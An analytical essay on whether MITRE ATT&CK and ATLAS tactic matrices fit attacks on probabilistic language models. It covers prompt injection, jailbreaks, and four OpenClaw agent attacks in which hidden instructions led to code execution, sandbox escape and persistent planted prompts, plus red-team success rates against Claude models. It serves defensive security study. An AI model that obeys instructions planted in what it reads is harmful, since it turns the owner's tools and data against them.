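# Do ATT&amp;CK-style tactic matrices fit attacks on probabilistic AI models?

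## Tactic matrices and models whose answers vary

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what intruders do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, compiles it from reports of real intrusions. Security teams use it to describe an attack they have suffered, to find the kinds of attack they would miss, and to plan exercises. The catalogue is a table, or matrix, with attackers' goals as the column headings and the methods of reaching each goal underneath. In 2021 MITRE launched a companion, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which applies the same format to attacks on AI. ATLAS grew out of a matrix that MITRE and Microsoft built in 2020.

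Security specialists disagree about whether ATT&CK-style matrices suit attacks on probabilistic AI models. ATT&CK mostly describes attacks on software that responds to the same input the same way each time, bugs included. A chatbot may refuse a request and then grant the same request a minute later, so people who test chatbots tend to report the percentage of attempts that succeed. How much this difference matters depends on what a matrix records.

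### One intrusion in ATT&CK

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department receives an email with an invoice attached. The attachment hides a program that starts when the clerk opens the file. It records everything the clerk types, including the password to the company's file server. That night the attacker logs in with the password and copies two years of contracts to an online storage account.

ATT&CK sorts these events by purpose. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, and a *technique* is a way of reaching that goal. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes tactics as the why and techniques as the how. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same method. A *procedure* is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique, so two groups can use all the same techniques without sharing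 any procedures.

| What happened | Tactic | Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk opens the invoice | Initial Access | Phishing (sub-technique: Spearphishing Attachment) | A forged bill from a real supplier, sent to the accounts desk |
| The program records the password | Credential Access | Input Capture (sub-technique: Keylogging) | The specific program, and where on the machine it hid |
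| The attacker copies the contracts | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service | The storage account, and the hour of the transfer |

Some techniques appear under more than one tactic. Keylogging is listed under Collection as well as Credential Access, because an attacker may want the typed text for its own sake. An analyst classifying an incident therefore has to identify the attacker's goal before the method. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) describes reading threat reports by hand, identifying the tactic behind each behaviour, and then choosing the most specific technique that the report supported, or the parent technique if there was too little detail for a sub-technique. It reports that this was the hardest part of the job, and the size of the table explains why. In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the matrix for company networks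 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Mobile phones and industrial control systems have their own matrices.

Each technique also has a permanent identifier. Phishing is T1566 even if a vendor or a foreign police force calls it something else, and detection software can attach the same code to an alert.

### What an ATLAS entry contains

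ATLAS takes most of its tactics from ATT&CK. Of the 16 tactics in the 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, 14 have a cross-reference to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways of reaching a model, from typing into a public product to holding its internal parameters, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in model to practise on or poisoning the target's training data. MITRE intends the two matrices to be used together, and a real incident may need both. However, the shared tactics can differ. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains, but the later ATLAS release had not split it.

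Each technique in the file has an identifier, a description and, where one exists, the matching ATT&CK technique. The file also lists the kinds of system each technique applies to, which can be predictive, generative or agentic AI, or an ordinary company network. Agentic AI here means language models that can call tools such as email and act over several steps. ATLAS also contains mitigations, measures that may stop a technique from working, and case studies, which break recorded attacks down into the techniques used.

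Since September 2025 every technique has carried a maturity label as well. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defined the three values:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise, meaning an authorised mock attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

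For instance, the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting published models, data and software to prepare an attack, is labeled "realized". Its sub-technique for datasets is labeled "demonstrated", and mining conference papers for details of a victim's AI is labeled only "feasible". The label is a grade of evidence, and one success in the right setting is enough to receive it. A technique that works nine times in ten can therefore have the same label as one that works once in a thousand tries. The technique entries have no field for a success rate.

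MITRE (2023) described the sources of ATLAS as observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, describes the case studies less exactly, as real attacks on real systems, which is true of only some of them. For example, Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite an entry from the 2026.08 release about an attack on Slack's AI assistant. The entry lists the actor as PromptArmor, a security firm that reported the weakness.

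Published figures for the size of ATLAS disagree, mostly because they refer to different releases. At the launch in June 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders gives about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170 "techniques" and the same 57 case studies, apparently counting techniques and sub-techniques together for the same release. The 2026.07 file still has a last-modified date of 27 May 2026, so the May counts probably held through July. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so these counts will soon be out of date.

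### Behaviour, flaws and sequences

Much of the argument about matrices runs together three kinds of document that security people use every day.

ATT&CK and ATLAS are lists of attacker behaviour. A company can train its staff, filter its mail and limit what a stolen password opens, but nobody can patch phishing, so it will remain a listed technique.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a list of flaws in products. MITRE launched it too, in 1999. Each CVE number identifies one specific flaw that someone can report and the maker can usually fix. AI products also receive these numbers. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data through the assistant without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but ATLAS has an entry for the method EchoLeak relied on, planting instructions in text that the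 assistant would read, which works against many products.

A kill chain models an attack as ordered stages, each of which the defender may interrupt. Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011, with seven stages running from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions on the target. Unlike a kill chain, a matrix doesn't require an order, so an intruder can skip columns, return to one several times, or pursue two goals at once.

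A critic who takes a matrix's columns for stages has misread the format, but the mistake is understandable. Reconnaissance is near the left edge and Impact is at the right. CyberDefenders tells its readers that going from left to right traces an attack from start to finish, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stores ATLAS tactics in a data field named "kill_chain". MITRE, which publishes the matrices, also gives this reading some support. Its definition of Reconnaissance mentions "other phases of the adversary lifecycle", which sounds like a sequence, but its definition of AI Model Access allows for attackers to use such access at any point from preparation to final damage.

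### Why the same request gets different answers

ATLAS covers many sorts of AI, including image classifiers and malware detectors, but the dispute has come to centre on language models. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them:

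$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature setting. If a user asks for the name of a fruit and only two tokens are possible, "apple" with a score of 4 and "pear" with a score of 2, the model answers "apple" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of "pear". Each token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so one early draw can change the whole answer. For example, a reply that happens to open with "Sorry" will usually continue as a refusal.

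A model's answers vary with its input as well as by chance, and that input includes more than the user's question. Damianakis and Psounis divide it into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool output. The same question asked on two different days may come with different documents, which makes it a different input. Two phrasings that a person would treat as the same request also produce different scores, and training does not guarantee that the model will respond to both in the same way.

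An operator can remove the element of chance by always taking the highest-scoring token. (In practice some variation often survives, because busy servers do the arithmetic in varying order.) It would be natural to think that this turns the model back into ordinary software, with attacks that either work or do not. For a single fixed text that is correct. The attacker's problem, though, is to find the text. Damianakis and Psounis write that problem as a search, here in slightly simplified notation:

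$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr_{R}\,[\,R \text{ achieves the attacker's objective}\,]$$

Here $x$ is the text that the attacker inserts, $R$ is the model's response, and the attacker wants the $x$ that makes success most probable. If the model always gives the same response to the same text, the probability of success for each $x$ is either 0 or 1, but there are as many texts to search as before. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens. No one can tell in advance which of them will work, so attackers still try a text, look at the response and adjust.

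An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of targets on which an attack works under stated conditions, can therefore measure either how often one text works when the attacker repeats it or how many of a collection of texts work at all. Damianakis and Psounis report the second kind of figure for two public contests, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML capture-the-flag, where only about 2% of the distinct texts people submitted achieved their objective. Many texts failed for each one that worked, but 2% is a poor guide to the chances of a skilled attacker with a few hours to spend, because such contests are open to beginners as well as experts and a failed draft counts as much as a finished attack.

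### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Two kinds of attack on language models come up constantly in this dispute.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, a shop might tell its support chatbot to discuss only the shop's own goods. If a customer types a message that gets the bot to recommend a rival shop, the injection is direct, because the attacker is the one talking to the model. If the same text is in a product review that the bot looks up for an innocent customer, the injection is indirect. Both attacks exploit the fact that the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart.

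A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to do what it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, a user might get a model trained not to swear to do so by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate in a comedy sketch. A jailbreak need not involve a third party, stolen data, or an operator whose instructions the user has overridden.

The terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap, and writers often swap them. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an operator or user. By these definitions, the pirate sketch is a jailbreak and cannot be an injection, because it was sent to a model with no operator's instructions. The rival-shop message is an injection that breaks the shop's rules but leaves the model's safety training untouched. NIST, the American standards agency, instead treated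 jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification in *6th January 2024* (Willison, 2024). The choice of definition matters because an injection usually has a victim other than the person typing, while a jailbreak may not.

### The objections and the defence

Critics of the matrix make three main objections. First, attacks on models succeed with some probability and rarely depend on a patchable flaw, so a table that lists only which techniques exist omits what a defender most needs to know. Second, many of these attacks take a single message, so columns designed for long intrusions either split one act into several or are left empty. Third, a jailbreak may be only misuse, meaning that someone with legitimate access uses a system for a purpose its provider forbids, in which case it does not belong in a table of intruders' goals.

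Defenders of the matrix answer that security teams need shared names for what attackers do, no matter how often each attack works. They add that the matrix was never a list of flaws or a prescribed order of steps.

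## The case for a matrix as a common language

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model that can search their mail and send messages. The assistant follows hidden instructions in an email and forwards a folder of old messages to a stranger. One of the messages contains a password, which the stranger uses to log in to the company's file server. The company's ordinary security analysts will probably investigate, and their tools may already attach ATT&CK codes to the stolen password and the odd login. Defenders of the matrix want those analysts to record the hidden instructions in the same way, as a technique listed under the attacker's goal. The whole incident then fits into a single record, and any company that receives it can look for the same codes in its own alerts.

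Microsoft made this argument in 2020, when it announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. It built the matrix with MITRE and with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses about the security of their machine learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. Security analysts in particular tended to see attacks on machine learning as a future problem. Microsoft therefore treated these attacks as an ordinary information security problem and copied the layout of ATT&CK, so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework.

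The survey is good evidence that businesses wanted help, but weaker evidence that they needed a matrix. Microsoft said it chose the format because analysts already used ATT&CK widely. That familiarity makes analysts more likely to read the new table, but it is little evidence that the table would describe the attacks well. Microsoft conceded that attacks on machine learning are "inherently different" from attacks on company networks.

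The same announcement later makes a better argument. Microsoft had found that attackers combined older methods, such as phishing and moving between machines inside a network, with attacks on the model itself. Some stole a model only as a step towards fooling it. If real attacks mix old and new methods, neither of two unrelated vocabularies would cover a whole attack.

MITRE and its partners still make the case in similar terms. MITRE (2026) called ATT&CK a common language for defence when it set up an advisory council for the framework in February. Cunningham and Dotter write that members of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works with companies, saw early on that AI security would need a shared language like the one that had transformed ordinary security. Sixteen organisations contributed to the centre's work on ATLAS, which produced more than 45 techniques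 and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Several of them, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products and have an interest in a format that their products already use. Banks and a hospital company also took part but have less to gain from promoting it.

A common language does not have to be a matrix. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from NIST, has the same aim but arranges attacks in a hierarchy. The matrix's main advantage over its rivals is that many people already know how to read one.

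People who praise the matrix as a common language may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last but supported by less evidence. The first is that the matrix helps people describe attacks to each other. The second is that it shows a company the gaps in its defences. The third is that companies that use it suffer fewer successful attacks.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own devices and talk to through messaging apps. It can run commands, read files and use its owner's accounts without constant supervision. In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) examined four attacks on OpenClaw that had come to light between 25 January and 3 February.

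| Attack | Way in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed controls | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the public internet | A researcher read stored credentials from a configuration file, then used the chat window to take full control of the container the agent ran in |
| Poisoned skill | An add-on in a public registry contained a hidden prompt | The add-on could run any code on the user's machine |
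| One-click takeover | The user followed a link to a malicious web page | The page changed the agent's settings, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the machine |
| Remote control | The agent read a web page with hidden instructions | The agent ran a program that planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts, so that the attacker could send it new orders |

MITRE broke each attack into steps and matched the steps to ATLAS techniques. In PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS case records, the attack through exposed controls has ten steps, each matched to a different technique. Two of the steps aim at Credential Access, the most frequent goal. MITRE then drew the four attack sequences on one graph to see which techniques recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the crucial ones "chokepoint techniques".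 The idea is that blocking a technique shared by several attacks interrupts all of them, even if they began differently.

The common techniques were direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Someone who read the original write-ups one at a time could easily have missed this, because they describe what look like four unrelated problems for four different people to fix: a badly configured server, a malicious add-on, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-25253, and a web page that imitates the model's control signals.

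MITRE's table of countermeasures is useful in the same way. It lists one measure, restricting the agent's use of tools when untrusted data is involved, against five techniques in four columns, from Initial Access to Impact. A team with time for only one change could reasonably choose that measure.

However, a technique can recur without being a chokepoint. In the attack through exposed controls, the researcher got the credentials from a file and used prompts to take over the container. A perfect defence against prompt injection would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of the credentials. MITRE also listed the countermeasure for changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation, so a defender who had identified that step as the right place to interrupt the attack did not yet have a recommended way to do it.

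Sundar writes of techniques that adversaries rely on, but security researchers carried out all four attacks in the graph. It therefore shows what a few researchers tried on a popular new product within ten days, and criminals may prefer other techniques. MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, but the maturity labels are too weak a basis for that, since a single success can be enough to assign one.

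The investigation also tested the vocabulary, with mixed results. MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but added that all the techniques had already appeared elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". Four attacks on one product were enough to show that the January vocabulary was incomplete. Defenders of the matrix can fairly reply that any vocabulary grows with use and that monthly releases let ATLAS add terms quickly, but an analyst labelling the first of these attacks on the day it appeared would still have lacked some of the codes.

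The best evidence in this episode for the claim about communication comes from OpenClaw's own maintainers. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft account of the threats to the product, uses ATLAS as its framework and invites contributors to report threats and propose attack chains. It is dated five days before MITRE's report, so the maintainers and MITRE were describing the same product in the same terms at about the same time.

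### New entries and a redrawn column

In October 2026, MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK itself. It announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in version 20 of the matrix for company networks. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid that reproduces version 20, lists two new techniques, Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), under Execution, the tactic for getting hostile code to run. 三村 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, that the release also added data theft through AI agents.

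ATT&CK already had an entry called Query Public AI Services, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists among the changes in version 19. That entry, which Rees shows under Reconnaissance, covers attackers who use AI services, while the prompt injection entries cover attacks on a model. Listing them under Execution treats a sentence that a model follows as the counterpart of a script that a computer runs. Analysts who have never opened ATLAS will now find prompt injection in the table they use every day. MITRE describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, so the new entries suggest that it regards prompt injection as something real attackers do.

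ATT&CK's new entries do not quite match the older ones in ATLAS. ATLAS has a single technique, LLM Prompt Injection, with direct, indirect and triggered variants. Triggered injections depend on a user's action or a system event. ATT&CK instead has two full techniques, and its Execution column has no separate entry for triggered injections. The ATLAS definition of direct injection also includes prompts meant only to produce harmful content, which many people would call jailbreaks.

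Data theft through agents overlaps as well, since ATLAS already had a technique called Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool. An analyst investigating the email assistant could therefore give the hidden instructions one code from ATT&CK and another from ATLAS, though MITRE publishes both. Cross-references between the two make the problem manageable, but a common language is meant to spare people this translation.

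MITRE can change the columns too. In April 2026 it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to SCYTHE, a company that sells software for simulated attacks, Stealth means the attacker stays out of sight while the security tools keep working, and Defense Impairment means the attacker damages the defender's ability to detect anything. This was a major change. In Rees's copy of version 20, the two new columns have 31 and 18 techniques.

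The split suggests that columns designed for network intrusions can be adapted to AI. ATLAS could use the same change. MITRE's OpenClaw report puts changes to an agent's configuration under Defense Evasion, which the ATLAS data defines as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. But an attacker who stops an agent from asking its owner for confirmation is not hiding from security software, so Defense Impairment would be a better description.

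Redrawing the matrix makes work for the people who adopted it early. SCYTHE points out that every detection rule, report and map that mentions Defense Evasion now has to point to one of the two new columns. The problem is common enough that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) presents a tool for listing what changed between two versions. Until everyone has updated, two companies may file the same act under different tactics because they use different releases.

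### Whether analysts choose the same label

Shared codes help only if people attach them to the same things. ATT&CK is a better place to test this than ATLAS because it has been in use for much longer. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) compared how the vendors of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, had tagged their detection rules with the ATT&CK techniques they thought each rule detected. A detection rule describes suspicious activity, such as a particular program starting with particular options, and raises an alert when a computer's logs match that description.

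The researchers took the rules as they stood in October 2022, 2,251 in all, and searched their descriptions for named threats, which could be a piece of malware, a hacking group or a CVE number. They found 191, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products. Then they checked whether the products had used the same techniques for the same threat:

| Threats compared | Technique labels | Labels the products agreed on |
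|---|---|---|
| 37 threats found in at least two products | 296 | 37 (12.5%) |
| 9 threats found in all three products | 141 | 4 (2.8%) |

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products had any technique in common, and they agreed completely on one other threat. For the hacking group FIN7, the three products used 14 techniques between them and shared none.

These figures make the labeling look worse than it is. A group like FIN7 does many different things, so if one vendor writes a rule for its phishing and another for its data theft, the labels should differ. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this. The 12.5% does not measure how often two analysts would agree about the same event.

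A handful of cases in which different rules detect the same behaviour provide more telling evidence. For example, Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that detects a standard utility called nslookup running with certain options. The rules are almost identical, so a single command can set off both. Elastic labels the behaviour Command and Control, meaning the attacker is sending orders to a machine, while Splunk labels it Exfiltration, meaning the attacker is stealing data. An analyst could interpret the same break-in quite differently depending on which product the company had bought.

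For CVE-2021-4034, a flaw that lets an ordinary user gain full control of a computer, Carbon Black chose the ATT&CK technique Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Elastic and Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. The researchers thought that both labels were valid and that MITRE's descriptions were hard to tell apart. They also found similar rules with different labels within a single product. When they showed their results to MITRE, one employee replied that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good.

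That reply is reasonable if the label's reader is an experienced analyst, who will look at the alert itself and see what happened. Virkud and colleagues agree that such readers are unlikely to be harmed. The reply works less well for software. A program that searches a year of alerts for one technique will miss alerts that another vendor has filed under a different one, and this kind of automatic matching is a large part of the reason for having permanent codes.

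The study concerned ordinary intrusions and an old version of ATT&CK, so its percentages do not apply to attacks on AI. But ATLAS does seem to have the kind of overlapping descriptions that caused the disagreement. MITRE's OpenClaw report lists the product weakness that each technique exploits. It gives the same sentence, about search results, messages and add-ons injecting instructions that the agent executes, for three techniques: Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, Drive-by Compromise and LLM Prompt Injection. The first two are under Initial Access and the third is under Execution. MITRE may intend analysts to apply more than one of them to the same event, as ATT&CK also allows (15.5% of the rules that Virkud and colleagues studied had several technique labels). But if three analysts each chose a different one, they could all defend their choice, and their records would not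 match.

The matrix therefore helps people communicate if they read the details, but it is doubtful that it helps machines that compare only the codes. Two analysts who disagree about a label can look up both entries and see what they disagree about, which they could not do with two vendors' private names.

### Coverage maps and security scores

Security teams look for gaps by colouring in the matrix cells for which they have a detection rule and studying the blank ones. This is a sensible use of the matrix, but treating the percentage of coloured cells as a score causes problems.

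Virkud and colleagues used a version of ATT&CK with 191 techniques. Carbon Black had at least one rule for 105 of them, so its coverage was 55%. Splunk's was 52% and Elastic's was 48%. One rule is enough to fill a cell in the matrix. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, System Binary Proxy Execution, but that cell counts the same as a cell with one unreliable rule. The vendors themselves rated many of the rules as low priority. When the researchers kept only the rules that the vendors scored as high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic.

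A blank cell can also be harmless. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of all 53 to find out why. For 21 of them, the suggested detection methods did not work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms, so a vendor aiming for 100% coverage would have to write bad rules. Another 13 targeted systems that these products don't monitor. Some techniques happen where the victim can't see them, such as reading a company's social media pages to learn about its staff.

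Still, two of the 53 blanks looked like real omissions, since the researchers could find no reason for them. One was Browser Information Discovery, in which an attacker looks through the victim's browser data. This activity should be visible in ordinary logs, but without a list of techniques it would have been hard to notice that all three products had left it out. MITRE's OpenClaw table similarly showed three techniques for which MITRE had no countermeasure to offer yet.

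A team can use the matrix to decide where to look for gaps, but a coloured cell is not proof of safety. Buyers sometimes treat it as proof. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked, and they found at least 19 vendors that used the framework in advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure". The researchers expected that insurers might soon consider coverage when setting premiums.

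MITRE's guidelines warn users not to treat the matrix as a bingo card, and its staff told the researchers that ATT&CK is not a complete list of attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, has made the same point in its case studies. In one, it examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone are not enough to judge how deep or how good the detection is. In another, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, it showed how high coverage can hide gaps in what a company has put in place.

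Virkud and colleagues blame the market more than MITRE. Vendors need something to put in a sales pitch, and a percentage is easy to understand. They ask MITRE to state more prominently how people should and should not use the framework. They also suggest that D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, is a better starting point for judging how prepared an organisation is, because it lists defences rather than threats. D3FEND would still be an incomplete measure, because two products can offer the same defence and differ greatly in how well they provide it.

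The same temptation exists with ATLAS and is probably stronger. MITRE lists guardrails, which filter a model's input and output, as a countermeasure to prompt injection. A company that installs a guardrail can colour in the cell for prompt injection even if the guardrail stops hardly any injections.

### Whether companies suffer fewer attacks

The strongest claim for the matrix, that using it improves security, has the least evidence. In a 2023 poster, *How do Endpoint Detection Products Make Use of MITRE ATT&CK?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far adopting ATT&CK had improved real-world security. Their full study the next year did not answer the question, because it measured rules and labels and did not count intrusions. The risk assessors they interviewed saw ATT&CK as a way to explain past incidents and did not use it to predict new ones.

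The work on AI doesn't fill this gap either. Microsoft's survey was about what businesses lacked before the matrix existed. MITRE's OpenClaw report recommends countermeasures without measuring how many attacks they stop. Cunningham and Dotter report that the centre has begun to write scripted mock attacks that a team can run against different models, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. These might eventually help, because a team could run the same script before and after changing its defences and compare the results. That would test the particular defence, though, and the matrix could be credited only with prompting the test.

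A direct test would have to compare companies that use the matrix with similar companies that do not, and similar companies would be hard to find. A company that maps its defences to ATT&CK or ATLAS usually has a capable security team, which would protect it to some extent even without the matrix. Attack counts are also unreliable, because a team that gets better at noticing intrusions will record more of them even if the true number is falling.

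## The objection that attacks succeed at a rate and cannot be patched

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, warned that prompt injection may never have a proper fix. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that security specialists misjudge the problem because it looks like an older one that does have a fix. (The NCSC withholds most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

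David C was writing about how to build products and did not discuss ATT&CK or ATLAS, but the argument gives critics of the matrix their best premise. If defenders can only make an attack rarer, they need to know how rare it is, and an ATLAS technique entry has no place to record that.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname, and a careless programmer has made it paste whatever they type straight into the command. An attacker can type text that ends the surname early and adds a new command, and the database will run it. Attackers have used this trick for nearly thirty years, sometimes to copy or alter a whole database. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims in the 2010s.

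The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses the command before it reads the surname, then only compares the surname with its records. If a customer enters SQL as a surname, the database searches for a person with that name and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type, because the rule holds for every input.

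A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, but the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the CV. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to give the recruiter priority, or add a detector for hidden instructions. All of these make the hidden line less likely to work. But a label is just more text for the model to interpret, and training only makes the model more likely to obey the recruiter.

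David C concludes there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. Someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally. Until then, the argument applies to the models companies are building into their products.

### The confusable deputy

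David C suggests that developers think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that has more privileges than the person making a request and mistakenly uses them on that person's behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler check the user's permissions instead of its own.

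A model that reads a stranger's email can't reliably make that check, because it may not be able to tell whether a request came from its user or from the email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary code outside the model.

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on social media. Under it, an email assistant that reads mail from strangers would be unable to forward its owner's messages, even if hidden instructions in that mail fooled the model every time.

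So the model's tendency to follow planted instructions cannot be patched, but the damage can often be prevented. The drawback is that the owner may have wanted an assistant that could both read mail from strangers and forward messages. The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do. Many companies will want the more useful assistant and will have to accept some chance of a successful attack.

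### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and the chance passes 50% on the 69th. A defence that blocks 90% of the attempts that used to work lowers $p$ to 0.1%, so the attacker needs 693 tries to reach the same chance. At one cent per try, the cost of getting there rises from about 70 cents to about seven dollars. The defence makes the attack more expensive, but an attacker who keeps trying will still get through.

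The formula assumes that every target is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that half the targets give way on 2% of tries and the other half are immune. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who chooses a target at random and tries 100 times now succeeds only 43% of the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.98^{100}\right) \approx 0.43$$

| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
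|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every target | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% for every target | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2% for half the targets, 0% for the rest | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |

In general, if each target has its own fixed success rate, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of breaking a randomly chosen target by repeated attempts, because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$. An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because the fiftieth attempt is then more likely to succeed than the first.

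An attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise doesn't need to attack any target more than once. If the average success rate across 1,000 targets is 1%, one attempt on each produces ten successes on average, even if some targets are much more vulnerable than others.

Making an attack more expensive is worth more if the defender can see failed attempts. Suppose the defender notices each failure with probability $q$ and then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one thing or the other happens will succeed with probability

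$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If $p$ is 1% and the defender notices one failure in ten, the attacker wins about 9% of the time. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% lowers that to about 1%. But if the defender never notices failures, $q$ is zero and the attacker eventually wins at either rate. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks and failed tool calls may expose them.

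### Attempts on the same target are not independent

Readers can now check the formula against figures in system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the results of attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade tried to plant instructions in 14 scenarios in which a model operates a computer through its screen, and had 200 attempts at each.

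Shade succeeded on 70 of 2,800 attempts (2.50%) against an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. If those attempts had been independent and all 14 scenarios equally hard, Shade would have had a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in each scenario, and would probably have succeeded in all of them. Instead, it succeeded in six, at a rate close to 6%, and failed on all 200 attempts in each of the other eight. Against another model, Claude Opus 5, all five of Shade's successes came in a single scenario.

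Figures for an older model show the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give the attacker a 98% chance of at least one success. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

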